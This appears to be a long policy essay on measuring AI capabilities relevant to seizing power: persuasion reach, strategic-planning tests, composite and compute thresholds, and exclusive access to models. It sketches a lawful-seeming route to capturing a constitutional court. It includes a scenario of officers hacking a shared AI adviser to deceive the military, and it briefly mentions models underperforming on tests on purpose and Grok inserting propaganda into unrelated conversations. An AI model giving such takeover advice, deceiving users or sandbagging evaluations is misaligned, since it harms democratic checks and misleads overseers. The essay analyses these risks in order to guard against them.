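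How much a model shifts public opinion depends partly on how many people talk to it. Suppose an opposition party has a model that shifts opinion by 13 points per conversation, but only 2% of voters agree to talk to it. The party gains about a quarter of a point overall. The government has an older model that shifts opinion by 5 points, but it puts the model in the app that people use to pay their taxes, and 40% of voters end up in a conversation. The government gains 2 points, about eight times as much as the opposition, even though its model has the lower persuasion score.

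Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an open political argument. That is true of a company whose customers can leave, but a government can require conscripts, pupils or civil servants to attend chatbot sessions. The higher estimates from survey experiments may therefore be a better guide to what a state could do. A state could also repeat the sessions before the effect faded. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated open conversations accumulate, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

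A chatbot's influence also depends on whether others can challenge it. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that chatbots persuade people less when they think the chatbot is politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that it also helps to warn people that someone can instruct a model to persuade or manipulate them. One version of the warning told participants which side the model was on. Newspapers and opposition parties could easily issue such warnings, but only if they can still reach the public.

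Equal access to models wouldn't fully solve the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign can use the best model, the model's supplier can still decide which positions it will argue for. World A, in which five developers have equally good models, offers some protection because a campaign that one supplier refuses can go to another. But if one chatbot has most of the users, its owner has an advantage that wouldn't show up in a comparison of the models.

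In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. No capability threshold would have warned of this, because the danger came from what the chatbot said and how many people used it, not from its ability to persuade. The insertions were so clumsy that people noticed at once, which supports the view that covert persuasion on a large scale is difficult.

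### Telling campaigning from dangerous influence

Even a perfect measure of persuasiveness would not show whether the persuasion was legitimate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that current models shift political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements do. But they consider persuasion central to democracy and see the danger in conditions such as foreign interference, manipulation of vulnerable people and large-scale misinformation. A model's score would be the same with or without those conditions.

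Google DeepMind's researchers define rational persuasion as giving people facts and reasons to weigh, and manipulation as bypassing or undermining their ability to reason. The distinction is sensible, and testers can count how often a model uses manipulative techniques. But Akbulut and colleagues found that this count did not consistently predict whether the model changed anyone's mind. Their measure of success also includes every change of mind, whether manipulation or good arguments caused it.

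An honest campaign can also contribute to power concentration. If a ruling party has a million tireless advocates who make only true claims, and its opponents have none, voters will hear the true claims that favour the ruling party. A test for manipulation would not detect this imbalance.

An extreme persuasion score could be enough of a warning by itself, because a model that met OpenAI's old Critical level would go far beyond ordinary campaigning, whoever controlled it. Current models seem far from that level. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first two experiments, 48% of the participants who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups. These participants also gave up nothing by changing their minds in a survey, as they would by acting against their own interests. Testing for the Critical level would be difficult, because researchers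 can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm. A leader could also win several close elections with a much weaker model.

Examining how persuasive content reaches people may be more useful than examining the model. Velez and colleagues recommend that risk evaluations measure how often people encounter such content in ordinary use. They also suggest that independent auditors put the same questions to a public chatbot over time and check whether its answers become more political. Such an audit could catch a company quietly steering millions of users, because the steering has to appear in the chatbot's answers, but it would not catch a model sending private messages to twenty army officers.

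## Strategic planning as a warning sign

Before sending persuasive messages to twenty army officers, someone has to work out which officers matter, what each of them wants, and when to approach them. AI that did this well could make every other route to power more dangerous by telling its user which to try and when. Strategic planning combines several skills that testers could measure separately.

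| Skill | How an aspiring autocrat might use it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Estimating whether the army would obey an unlawful order | Collect probabilities for future events and score them afterwards |
| Modelling opponents | Guessing how the opposition will respond to a decree | Have the model predict a rival's moves in a wargame |
| Bargaining and alliance-building | Finding an offer that would make a small party change sides | Have the model negotiate with people or other models |
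| Finding legal openings | Weakening a court without breaking the law | Compare the model's proposals with those of constitutional lawyers |
| Carrying a plan through | Keeping up a campaign against the courts for two years | Have the model run a simulated organisation for months |

### What a leader could do with better advice

Forethought argues that a leader with exclusive access to a large and skilled AI workforce could dismantle checks and balances "while maintaining plausible deniability". Suppose a president wants to get rid of a hostile constitutional court. Sacking the judges would be illegal and would cause protests. An adviser might instead suggest lowering the judges' retirement age as part of a pension reform, filling the vacancies with allies, and then asking the friendlier court to approve a new electoral map. Lawyers could defend each step, and each step would make the next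 one easier.

Forethought suggests that some leaders would consider a coup only after they used a model without guardrails and its advice was that seizing power was the best way to achieve their goals. Keeping such models away from leaders could therefore prevent some coup attempts before anyone decides to make them.

Forethought is unsure how much AI would add here because extra people seem to help less in politics than in technology. It is fairly easy to imagine what a million extra researchers could do, but a president with a thousand advisers isn't obviously better advised than one with ten. Superhuman strategy would therefore have to come mostly from better judgement.

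Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also treats strategic advice as a danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. One of his fears is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategist serving someone who wants power. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* ranks this as less frightening than a "Silicon Oligarchy" or a "Corporate State". But a good strategist could help someone bring about either.

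### Forecasting and reading opponents

Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) scored 0.096 on a test called ForecastBench, and the general public scored about 0.121. It also reports that leading models perform at close to the public's level.

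*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports better results for AI, describing a forecasting system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, though it also calls that test relatively easy. Part of the difference probably comes from the system's tools, especially those for searching the news. A developer that tested a model without such tools could underestimate what a determined user could do with it.

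Even so, matching superforecasters would be a modest advantage on questions like these. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.096 if always 89% sure and about 0.121 if always 86% sure.

Good forecasts also don't guarantee good decisions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual $100 bets. The models agreed on the likeliest result in 92% of matches, yet their returns ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain. None had a better Brier score than the betting market, which anyone can consult for free. Exclusive forecasts would be more useful on questions without a public market, such as whether a particular general would resign.

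Wargames test whether a model can predict an opponent. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model predicted its opponent's move, announced an action, and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the announced one. Payne scored the possible actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini 3 Flash's by 149.

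Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against the other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and wrongly treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won.

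Struggles for power often have deadlines too, such as an election or a court ruling, so a test without deadlines could give a misleading score. But Payne's tournament was small and had no human players, and newer models have since replaced all three models it tested. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

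Armed forces are already exploring this use of AI. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO wargame about the Arctic that tested whether AI could simulate an adversary, a role that usually requires scarce human experts. A president could use the same method to rehearse a confrontation with parliament.

### Bargaining and finding legal openings

Most recent bargaining tests involve trade. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six AI agents ran the farmers, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee market for 90 days. Each agent could deal with any other and tried to maximise its own income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most, closely followed by GPT-6 Astra.

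*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8-Max-Preview did best among the models with downloadable weights. It finished with an average of ¥416,252, 38% more than the runner-up, and got lower prices from suppliers as it placed repeat orders.

Learning to deal with the same counterpart over time would also help someone build a coalition. But bargaining over coffee beans is simpler than recruiting a general, because both traders know what money is worth and can complete the deal at once. A general has to decide whether the plotter will keep a promise after taking power, when no court will enforce it.

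Payne's games come closer to that problem. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust, and then often went further than it had announced when the stakes were high, a pattern that would be useful to a plotter. However, no model made a concession in any of the 21 games, even when it was losing, and an adviser that never suggested giving ground would be bad at helping a plotter form alliances.

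A model's ability to find legal openings is harder to test. A model could do very well on a law exam without noticing that a pension reform could be used to capture a court. Testers could give it a real constitution, ask for lawful ways to postpone an election, and have constitutional lawyers judge the answers. But the lawyers might disagree, and an argument only works if judges and officials accept it, which depends on who they are and how much pressure they face. Publishing the best answers would also show aspiring autocrats which methods to use.

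### Carrying out a plan over months

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put models in charge of a simulated software company for 500 days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers. It could set prices, pay for research and advertising, and negotiate with large clients. It had to infer how satisfied its customers were from cancellations, complaints and social media posts. Competitors and the economy kept changing, and the effects of a mistake often appeared much later.

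Most models struggled to avoid bankruptcy. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished their best runs with more money than they started with, and none did so consistently. All of them did worse than a program that followed fixed rules and used no language model. Opus 4.8 at first attracted more customers than Fable 5, but it had none left by the middle of the simulation.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread in a simulation of a start-up's first year. Only three of the 12 models consistently ended with more than their initial $200,000, though the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million.

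These results suggest that in the first half of 2026 most models could not reliably carry out a long plan by themselves. Newer models will probably do better. More importantly, a leader doesn't need a model that can work alone. The leader's staff can remember the plan, correct mistakes and ignore bad suggestions, so good advice at a few decisive moments might be enough. A threshold based on how well models run simulated companies could therefore be reached long after the models' advice had become useful to a leader.

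A better test would compare teams of experienced political staff with and without the model, much as testers compare novices in biology. It would still face the problems that have probably kept strategy out of safety frameworks.

### Why no major developer has a strategy threshold

No major developer has a capability threshold for strategic planning, and even people who worry about seizures of power tend not to propose one. In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI creates the conditions for "a surprise seizure of power". But Amodei would require outside tests only for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and would let the government block a model only for those four risks. The essay proposes separate rules for abuses of state power, such as subjecting autonomous weapons to oversight by courts and legislatures.

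One likely reason is that nobody agrees on a test. *Business Arena* (2026) describes why business is hard to simulate. Real markets have hidden information and no single correct course of action to grade against, while simplified markets leave out much of what makes business hard. A simulated government would have the same problem. It could also reward the wrong skill. Chen and colleagues point out that in an earlier test, a supplier played by a language model could reward an agent for making unrealistic promises. Politicians played by language models might be fooled just as easily.

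Feedback is also slow, because a plan to capture a court may take years. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) had models and 346 managers predict which of 30 crowdfunding projects would raise the most money. The fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The results came quickly because a crowdfunding campaign is over within weeks.

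There are also too few cases to show whether a model's advice helps. Suppose it raised a leader's chance of winning a constitutional fight from 50% to 60%, which could matter a great deal to a country. Researchers would need to observe nearly 400 fights with the model's advice and nearly 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

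Simulations can supply hundreds of contests, but a model's results depend on its rivals. An agent's income in CoffeeBench depends on what the other five agents do, so a model that comes first against weak traders might come last against strong ones. CEO-Bench avoids this by comparing every model with the same fixed program. That makes the scores easier to compare, but we can't tell from them whether a model would give its user an advantage over opponents who also had AI.

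Finally, strategic skills, like lobbying and litigation, are part of ordinary useful work. A developer couldn't remove them without ruining its product, and customers will pay for models that are better at them.

### The case for sharing strategic advice

Forethought recommends making strategic capabilities public wherever possible. It is more cautious about other capabilities, and would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems and not share military research abilities widely. It treats strategy differently because it thinks most uses would benefit society and wide access would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, with extremely powerful persuasion as the main possible exception.

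Wide access would help opponents anticipate a power grab. In the example of the constitutional court, an opposition lawyer could ask the same model how a president might capture the court. If the answers included a change to the retirement age, the opposition could challenge the pension reform before any vacancies appeared. Forethought adds that AI could estimate the risk of a coup and suggest ways to reduce it.

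If public release would be too dangerous, Forethought wants a range of trusted people to have the same access as the head of state and the developer's executives. These people would include auditors, journalists, legislators from several parties, officials from friendly countries, and the developer's board and many of its employees. If that were impossible, they should at least be able to monitor how others use the capability. A strategy threshold would therefore make more sense if crossing it required the developer to widen access or let outsiders inspect the logs, instead of withdrawing the model from the public.

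The main drawback of sharing is that it also helps ambitious people who now lack good advice. A clumsy populist who would have overreached and lost might succeed with a patient adviser. Cheap advice probably still helps the weaker side more, because presidents and billionaires can already hire good strategists, while small parties and local newspapers can't. This may not hold in countries where the courts and the opposition are too weak to act on a warning.

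Sharing also works better when the advice comes from several independent developers. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most military personnel use the same AI adviser because it is the best available. A few officers hack it and have it tell everyone that a coup already has broad support. The deception is possible because everyone relies on one system, even though nobody lacks access to it.

### When one side has more computing power

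Two people with the same model may get very different advice if one of them can run far more copies or let each copy think for longer. Forethought acknowledges this and says rules against misuse remain especially important when people share access to a model but not the computing power needed for the best results. Mowshowitz goes further in *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reply to Amodei's January essay, and expects the advantage to go to whoever has capital and the most "geniuses in the data centers" willing to cooperate.

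The evidence from business simulations is a little more reassuring. In YC-Bench, the model GLM-5 earned an average of $1.21 million, about 95% as much as Claude Opus 4.6, and cost one-eleventh as much to run. This compares two different models rather than one model with different amounts of computing power. Still, it suggests that much more expensive advice can be only slightly better, which fits Forethought's doubt about the value of extra advisers.

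The objection is stronger for work that can be divided among many copies. Suppose a president uses 500 copies of a model, each following one legislator and updating a separate plan for that legislator every day. If the opposition can afford only ten copies, it has to guess which legislators the president will approach and leaves 490 unwatched.

Public money could reduce this gap. Some parliaments already pay for opposition parties' researchers, and they could also pay for computing power. But a president would still get better advice from the same model, because a president can give it intelligence reports that the opposition isn't allowed to see.

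## Combining several capabilities into one threshold

Capturing a court takes strategic advice, but someone also has to draft the pension reform, persuade voters to accept it, and perhaps break into the opposition's email. One model might be fairly good at all of these tasks but not good enough at any of them to reach the threshold for that skill. A composite threshold, which depends on several capabilities together, is meant to catch such a model.

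### Why breadth can be dangerous

Suppose a plan has four steps that each require a different skill, and it fails if any step fails. A broad model has a 65% chance of success at each step. A specialist has a 95% chance at one step and a 20% chance at each of the others. If the outcomes are independent, the plan works about 18% of the time with the broad model (0.65⁴) and less than 1% of the time with the specialist (0.95 × 0.2³). A developer that set a threshold of 70% for each skill would flag only the specialist.

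The comparison changes if people can do the steps that the specialist model is bad at. If human experts do the other three steps and succeed at each 60% of the time, the specialist's plan works about 21% of the time, slightly more often than the broad model's. A president with a capable staff may therefore gain more from a model with one outstanding skill than from a broad one. Breadth matters most to someone who has no such staff or has to hide the plan from them.

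### All, any or an average

The scores below are an illustration, on an invented scale from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 70.

| System | Research | Hacking | Persuasion | Strategy | All skills at 70? | Any skill at 70? | Average at 70? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 | 30 | 90 | no | yes | yes (75) |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | yes | yes | yes (70) |
| R | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | no | yes | no (40) |

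A rule that requires all four skills catches only Q, although P is much better at three of them. The rule would make sense if nobody could take power without a persuasive model, but a group with an automated army might hardly need one, and other groups could hire people to do the persuading.

Safety frameworks already use the "any" rule, which requires safeguards when a model crosses at least one of the listed thresholds. Under this rule, all three systems require safeguards. Whether R is a false alarm depends on which skill it excels at. A system that scores 100 on research might help build another system with the skills it lacks, but one that scores 100 only on persuasion could not.

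The average catches P and Q and leaves out R. But an average can't be higher than the highest score in it, so a threshold of 70 on the average will never catch a model that separate thresholds of 70 miss, and it will miss some that they catch. To catch a broad model that scores 65 on everything, a developer would have to lower the threshold on the average, perhaps to 60, and keep the separate thresholds at 70. The developer could also count skills instead of averaging them. Requiring at least 60 on three of the four skills would catch P, Q and the broad model, but not R.

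### How weights decide the result

The average in the table gives each skill a weight of 25%. If persuasion has a weight of *w* and the other three skills share the rest, P's score is 90 − 60*w*, which is below the threshold of 70 when *w* is more than a third. With 40% on persuasion, for example, P scores 66. R reaches 70 if research has a weight of at least 62.5%. Q scores 70 whatever the weights are. A committee could therefore move P below the threshold or bring R up to it by changing the weights, without running any new tests.

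Nobody has the data to choose the weights properly. Researchers would need to know how much each skill adds to the chance of a successful seizure of power, and there has been no AI-enabled coup to learn from. The right weights would also differ between plotters, since a leader who already controls the television stations has less use for a persuasive model. A developer that had to pay for the safeguards would have a reason to prefer weights that kept its models below the threshold. Setting the weights before testing would make them harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't make them correct.

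An average also depends on the units used to score each skill. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. This undermines an average, which treats 20 points on one test as worth 20 points on another, but a threshold for one skill can still work because it only has to separate models above a certain point from models below it. If the testers in the example recorded the logarithm of each score, every system would keep its rank on every skill, but P's average would correspond to a score of about 68, and P would no longer cross the threshold.

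A composite score gives zero weight to any skill it leaves out. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank models on a composite benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, cybersecurity and chip design. They leave out government because they want to track the fields where the best models will have the most impact. That is reasonable for their purpose, but anyone worried about power concentration would probably start with government. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in their November ranking, even though they call it bad at software engineering.

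### What general indices show

A general index replaces hand-picked weights with statistical ones. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the results together. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

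The benchmarks that carry the most information about general capability influence the result most, but they may not be the ones that matter most for taking power. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its field, so a model like R could be dangerous and still rank poorly. Epoch's separate index for hacking includes many tests that the general one leaves out.

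Models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software engineering. An overall threshold of 165 would have included Astra but excluded Fable, the stronger model in software engineering.

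The model might soon have crossed the threshold. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in late October. Epoch recalculates every score as new results arrive, so a model can cross a fixed threshold without improving.

An index can also rise while one of the skills that matter gets worse. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor on the company's general index but 3 points lower on its index of coding agents. The drop came mainly from one test, in which the new model left key facts out of its answers more often.

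### Task length as a measure

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than an index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes on tasks at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. A threshold of 40 hours would refer to tasks that take an expert about a week of work.

METR's time horizon has become less reliable for the best models. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short. It added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded that the capabilities were getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving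 exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations for one task, METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Plotting a seizure of power also requires judgement, so a time horizon based mostly on programming could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Even for programming, a model's exact time horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the speed of improvement hardly changed under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. If horizons double every four months, that is an error of nearly five months each way. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation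 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Some forecasters use a model's general index score to estimate its time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such estimates with data on how AI performed in real work at OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, so the two needn't match exactly. But with a gap this large, a model could cross a threshold based on estimated horizons long before it could do the work the threshold was supposed to represent.

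### Training compute as a stand-in

The EU AI Act initially classifies general-purpose models by training compute rather than by tested skills. A model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can extend these duties to models below the threshold.

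Computing power has advantages as a trigger. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much it will use, so the warning can come before the model exists. Doing badly on a test can't hide a model's training compute, and nobody has to agree on how much weight to give each capability.

However, the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a developer's normal progress, then two years later a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about a ninth of the computing power, well below the Act's threshold. The Act also doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer questions. This has mattered more since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found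 that the best scores on its index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason this way.

The threshold is also too low to separate today's leading models from one another, so it is nearly useless as a sign that one holder has pulled ahead. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above it.

### Several models and tools together

All these measures apply to one model at a time. Suppose a company has four specialised systems like R, each scoring 100 on a different skill and 20 on the other three. Each system averages 40, so neither the average nor the "all" rule would flag any of them. But whoever runs all four can use a system that scores 100 on each skill. If training each system took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would have used 1.6 × 10²⁵ in total, but no single system would have crossed the EU's threshold.

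The "any" rule would catch these four specialists, but tools can defeat it as well. A model that scores 65 on hacking by itself might reach 75 with a good program for scanning networks and more attempts at each target. Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can make new safeguards necessary even if the model hasn't changed. METR's results describe each model with a scaffold that METR chose, so a holder with better tools could do more than the published figure suggests.

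Testers could instead score the strongest combination of capabilities that someone could put together. A developer could do this for its own models, though it would have to repeat the test whenever it added a tool. But if a president bought a different model from each of three companies and connected them to police databases, no single developer could test the combined system. Each company could truthfully report that its model was below the threshold even if the combined system was above it.

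### Testing whole tasks

Testing a whole task avoids having to weight each capability, because the testers only check whether the system completes the task. A weak skill counts against the system only as much as it hinders the task, and the system may find a way around it.

Testing models on realistic work can give sharply different results from an index. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and Mantell and Stewart reported in October that AI could not yet replace Epoch's staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for an employee either, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index. AI agents also do substantially worse when METR assesses their work as a whole than when a program checks specific requirements.

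A composite built from separate skills may overstate what a model can do alone. Whole-task tests have limits too, because testers can only simulate a seizure of power, and there are many ways to attempt one. A developer would need several of these tests and a rule for combining them, most likely the "any" rule, so it would still have to combine results, though on a smaller scale.

### Could anyone settle whether a model had crossed?

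Experience with capability thresholds for biological weapons is discouraging. Anthropic admitted in February 2026 that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

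That was one danger, with a fairly clear account of how it would cause harm. A composite threshold for power concentration would need similar judgements about several skills, some of which have no good tests. Automated research has proved difficult to assess even with privileged access. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had "multiple plausible interpretations".

The rule for combining scores also affects how much testing errors matter. Q's true scores are all exactly 70. If each test is equally likely to read too high or too low, and the errors are independent, Q will pass each test half the time. The "all" rule will then catch Q one time in 16, the "any" rule 15 times in 16, and the average half the time. Because independent errors partly cancel out, the typical error in the average of four equally reliable tests is half that of a single test. But averaging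 doesn't help if the errors have a common cause, such as a model that underperforms on purpose.

Anyone with an index's data and formula can calculate whether a model has passed 170, but it would still be unclear whether 170 is dangerous. Anthropic's biology thresholds do describe a recognisable danger, though nobody can say for certain whether a model has reached it. Even if a company or a legislature agreed on a number for a composite threshold, that wouldn't be evidence that a model above it could help anyone seize power.

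### Starting preparation early

If crossing a composite threshold only starts preparations, the threshold doesn't have to identify the danger, and a false alarm would do little harm. Karnofsky leaves some capabilities off the list of tripwires because another one seems likely to give early warning of them. A general index could give the same warning for the whole range of skills that help with seizing power, including those too hard to test directly.

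Anthropic's experience supports this use up to a point. It adopted its stricter safeguards for biological weapons in May 2025 while it was still uncertain, and says they proved feasible at a reasonable cost. But it also says its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Many protections against power concentration, such as laws on internal deployment, depend on those companies and governments. A legislature can avoid this problem by setting a numerical threshold in advance, as the EU did with training compute, so that nobody has to argue the case again when a model reaches it.

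The threshold has to be low enough to leave time to prepare. Suppose analysts judged that a model scoring 180 on Epoch's index could help a small group take power, and that setting up an independent audit body would take two years. With top scores rising 14 points a year, the work would have to start when the best model scored 152, barely above GPT-5's score. By October 2026 the best models had passed 166, which would leave at most a year at that rate, and less if progress sped up.

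The index would also have to include unreleased models, whose scores only their developers could calculate. Anthropic used a version of the index, built from public and internal benchmarks, in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the methodological note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. A rule that required every developer to report such scores for its internal models would be triggered months earlier than one that applied only after release.

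## Measuring who holds a system and how exclusively

Even if every developer reported its internal models' index scores, a regulator would know how good the best model was but not how many people could use it or how far behind everyone else was. Measuring exclusive access requires at least five other figures, and developers hold most of the data.

| Measure | Data needed | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
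| Capability lead over the next developer | Test scores for each developer's best model, released or not | Anyone can test released models; only the developer can score the others |
| Delay between internal use and outside access | The dates when staff, chosen customers and the public first got each model | The developer |
| Independent bodies with full-strength access | Contracts, the version each body gets, and who can cut it off | The developer and, for its own case, each body |
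| Insiders who can use the model unmonitored | Account permissions, logs and exemptions from logging | The developer's security staff |
| Shares of computing power | Chip sales, data centre sizes, rentals and internal allocations | Chip makers, cloud companies and developers |

### Concentration between projects and within them

Forethought expects access to become concentrated both between projects and within them. Fewer developers will be able to build the best models, or one will increase its lead over the rest, and fewer people within a project will be able to use what its developer has built.

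Cost is the most predictable cause of concentration between projects. In April 2025 Forethought cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and that data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a company has paid to develop a model, serving another customer costs little, so the industry has many features of a natural monopoly. A developer that gets ahead can also protect its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging them. Forethought thinks that if a government merged the projects into one, the merged project could have a lead of many years.

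Access within AI projects was still fairly broad in 2025. Employees could use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety guardrails, and the public got more restricted versions some months later. As companies restrict access further, a chief executive might justify an exemption by arguing that unmonitored use saves time or reduces legal liability, and a head of state could cite national security. Senior people can also direct more computing power to their own projects, so two employees with the same permissions may be able to do very different things.

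Access to a system can be spread across organizations but concentrated within each one, or the reverse. Suppose five rival companies have equally good models, but in each company only the chief executive can use the best one. Another country has a single national project in which 5,000 researchers have full access. The five executives can watch and expose one another, though nobody else in their companies has access to an equally good model. The 5,000 researchers can refuse or leak, but whoever runs the project can cancel all their accounts. A single score combining the two levels would hide this difference, so it seems better to report them separately.

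### The lead over the next developer

The best scores on Epoch's index have been rising by about 14 points a year, so a capability lead of 2 points equals about seven weeks. Epoch's score for Claude Fable 5.1 has changed by 2 points since Lee's comparison, so a lead that small is too small for the index to measure reliably.

Unreleased models can cause much larger errors. Suppose developer A's best public model scores 160 and developer B's scores 158, so outsiders see a lead of 2 points. If A also has an internal model at 172 and B's best internal model is at 160, the real lead is 12 points, or about ten months at the recent pace of improvement. Neither company has said anything false, and each knows only its own internal score.

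A general lead may also be the wrong one to measure, since two developers that are equally capable overall could be a year apart in hacking. The right comparison depends on whose power is in question. A chief executive's lead is over other companies, while a president who can compel every company in the country to hand over its models has a lead over whatever opponents can still use, which might be much larger.

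Some developers regard a lead as desirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic can set an example for the industry more effectively if it leads, because it can then "pull others upward with more force". He also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. The argument may be right about safety practices, but it gives a company a respectable reason to maintain the gap that a regulator would be trying to measure.

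### From internal use to outside access

Outsiders get access to a model in stages, so two dates are not enough to measure the delay before they get it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic staff were using Claude Mythos Preview heavily and a few selected customers had access, but everyone else was still waiting. When a developer later releases a filtered version, the delay ends for ordinary users but not for anyone who needs the model at full strength.

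The average delay before release is misleading because it leaves out models that a company never releases. Suppose a company releases three models after two, three and four months of internal use, and keeps a fourth inside for ten months with no plan to release it. The average delay is three months, but staff have had sole use of the fourth model for ten. It would be more informative to measure, on any given day, how capable the best internal model is and how long staff have had sole use of it.

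The unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August is an example. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company calls it Model 2, had no plans to release it, and was using it heavily for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. That explanation is reasonable, so withholding a model isn't by itself evidence of hoarding. But a company's staff can benefit from an exploratory model just as much as from a finished one.

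The gap can also be large despite a short delay if the public version is much weaker or customers can afford far less computing power than the developer uses.

### Counting independent holders

The number of organisations with access is a weak measure of how exclusively a system is held unless they can use the model at full strength and keep using it against the developer's wishes. The partners in Project Glasswing, for instance, may protect a country well against criminals but be a poor check on Anthropic if it can cut off their access.

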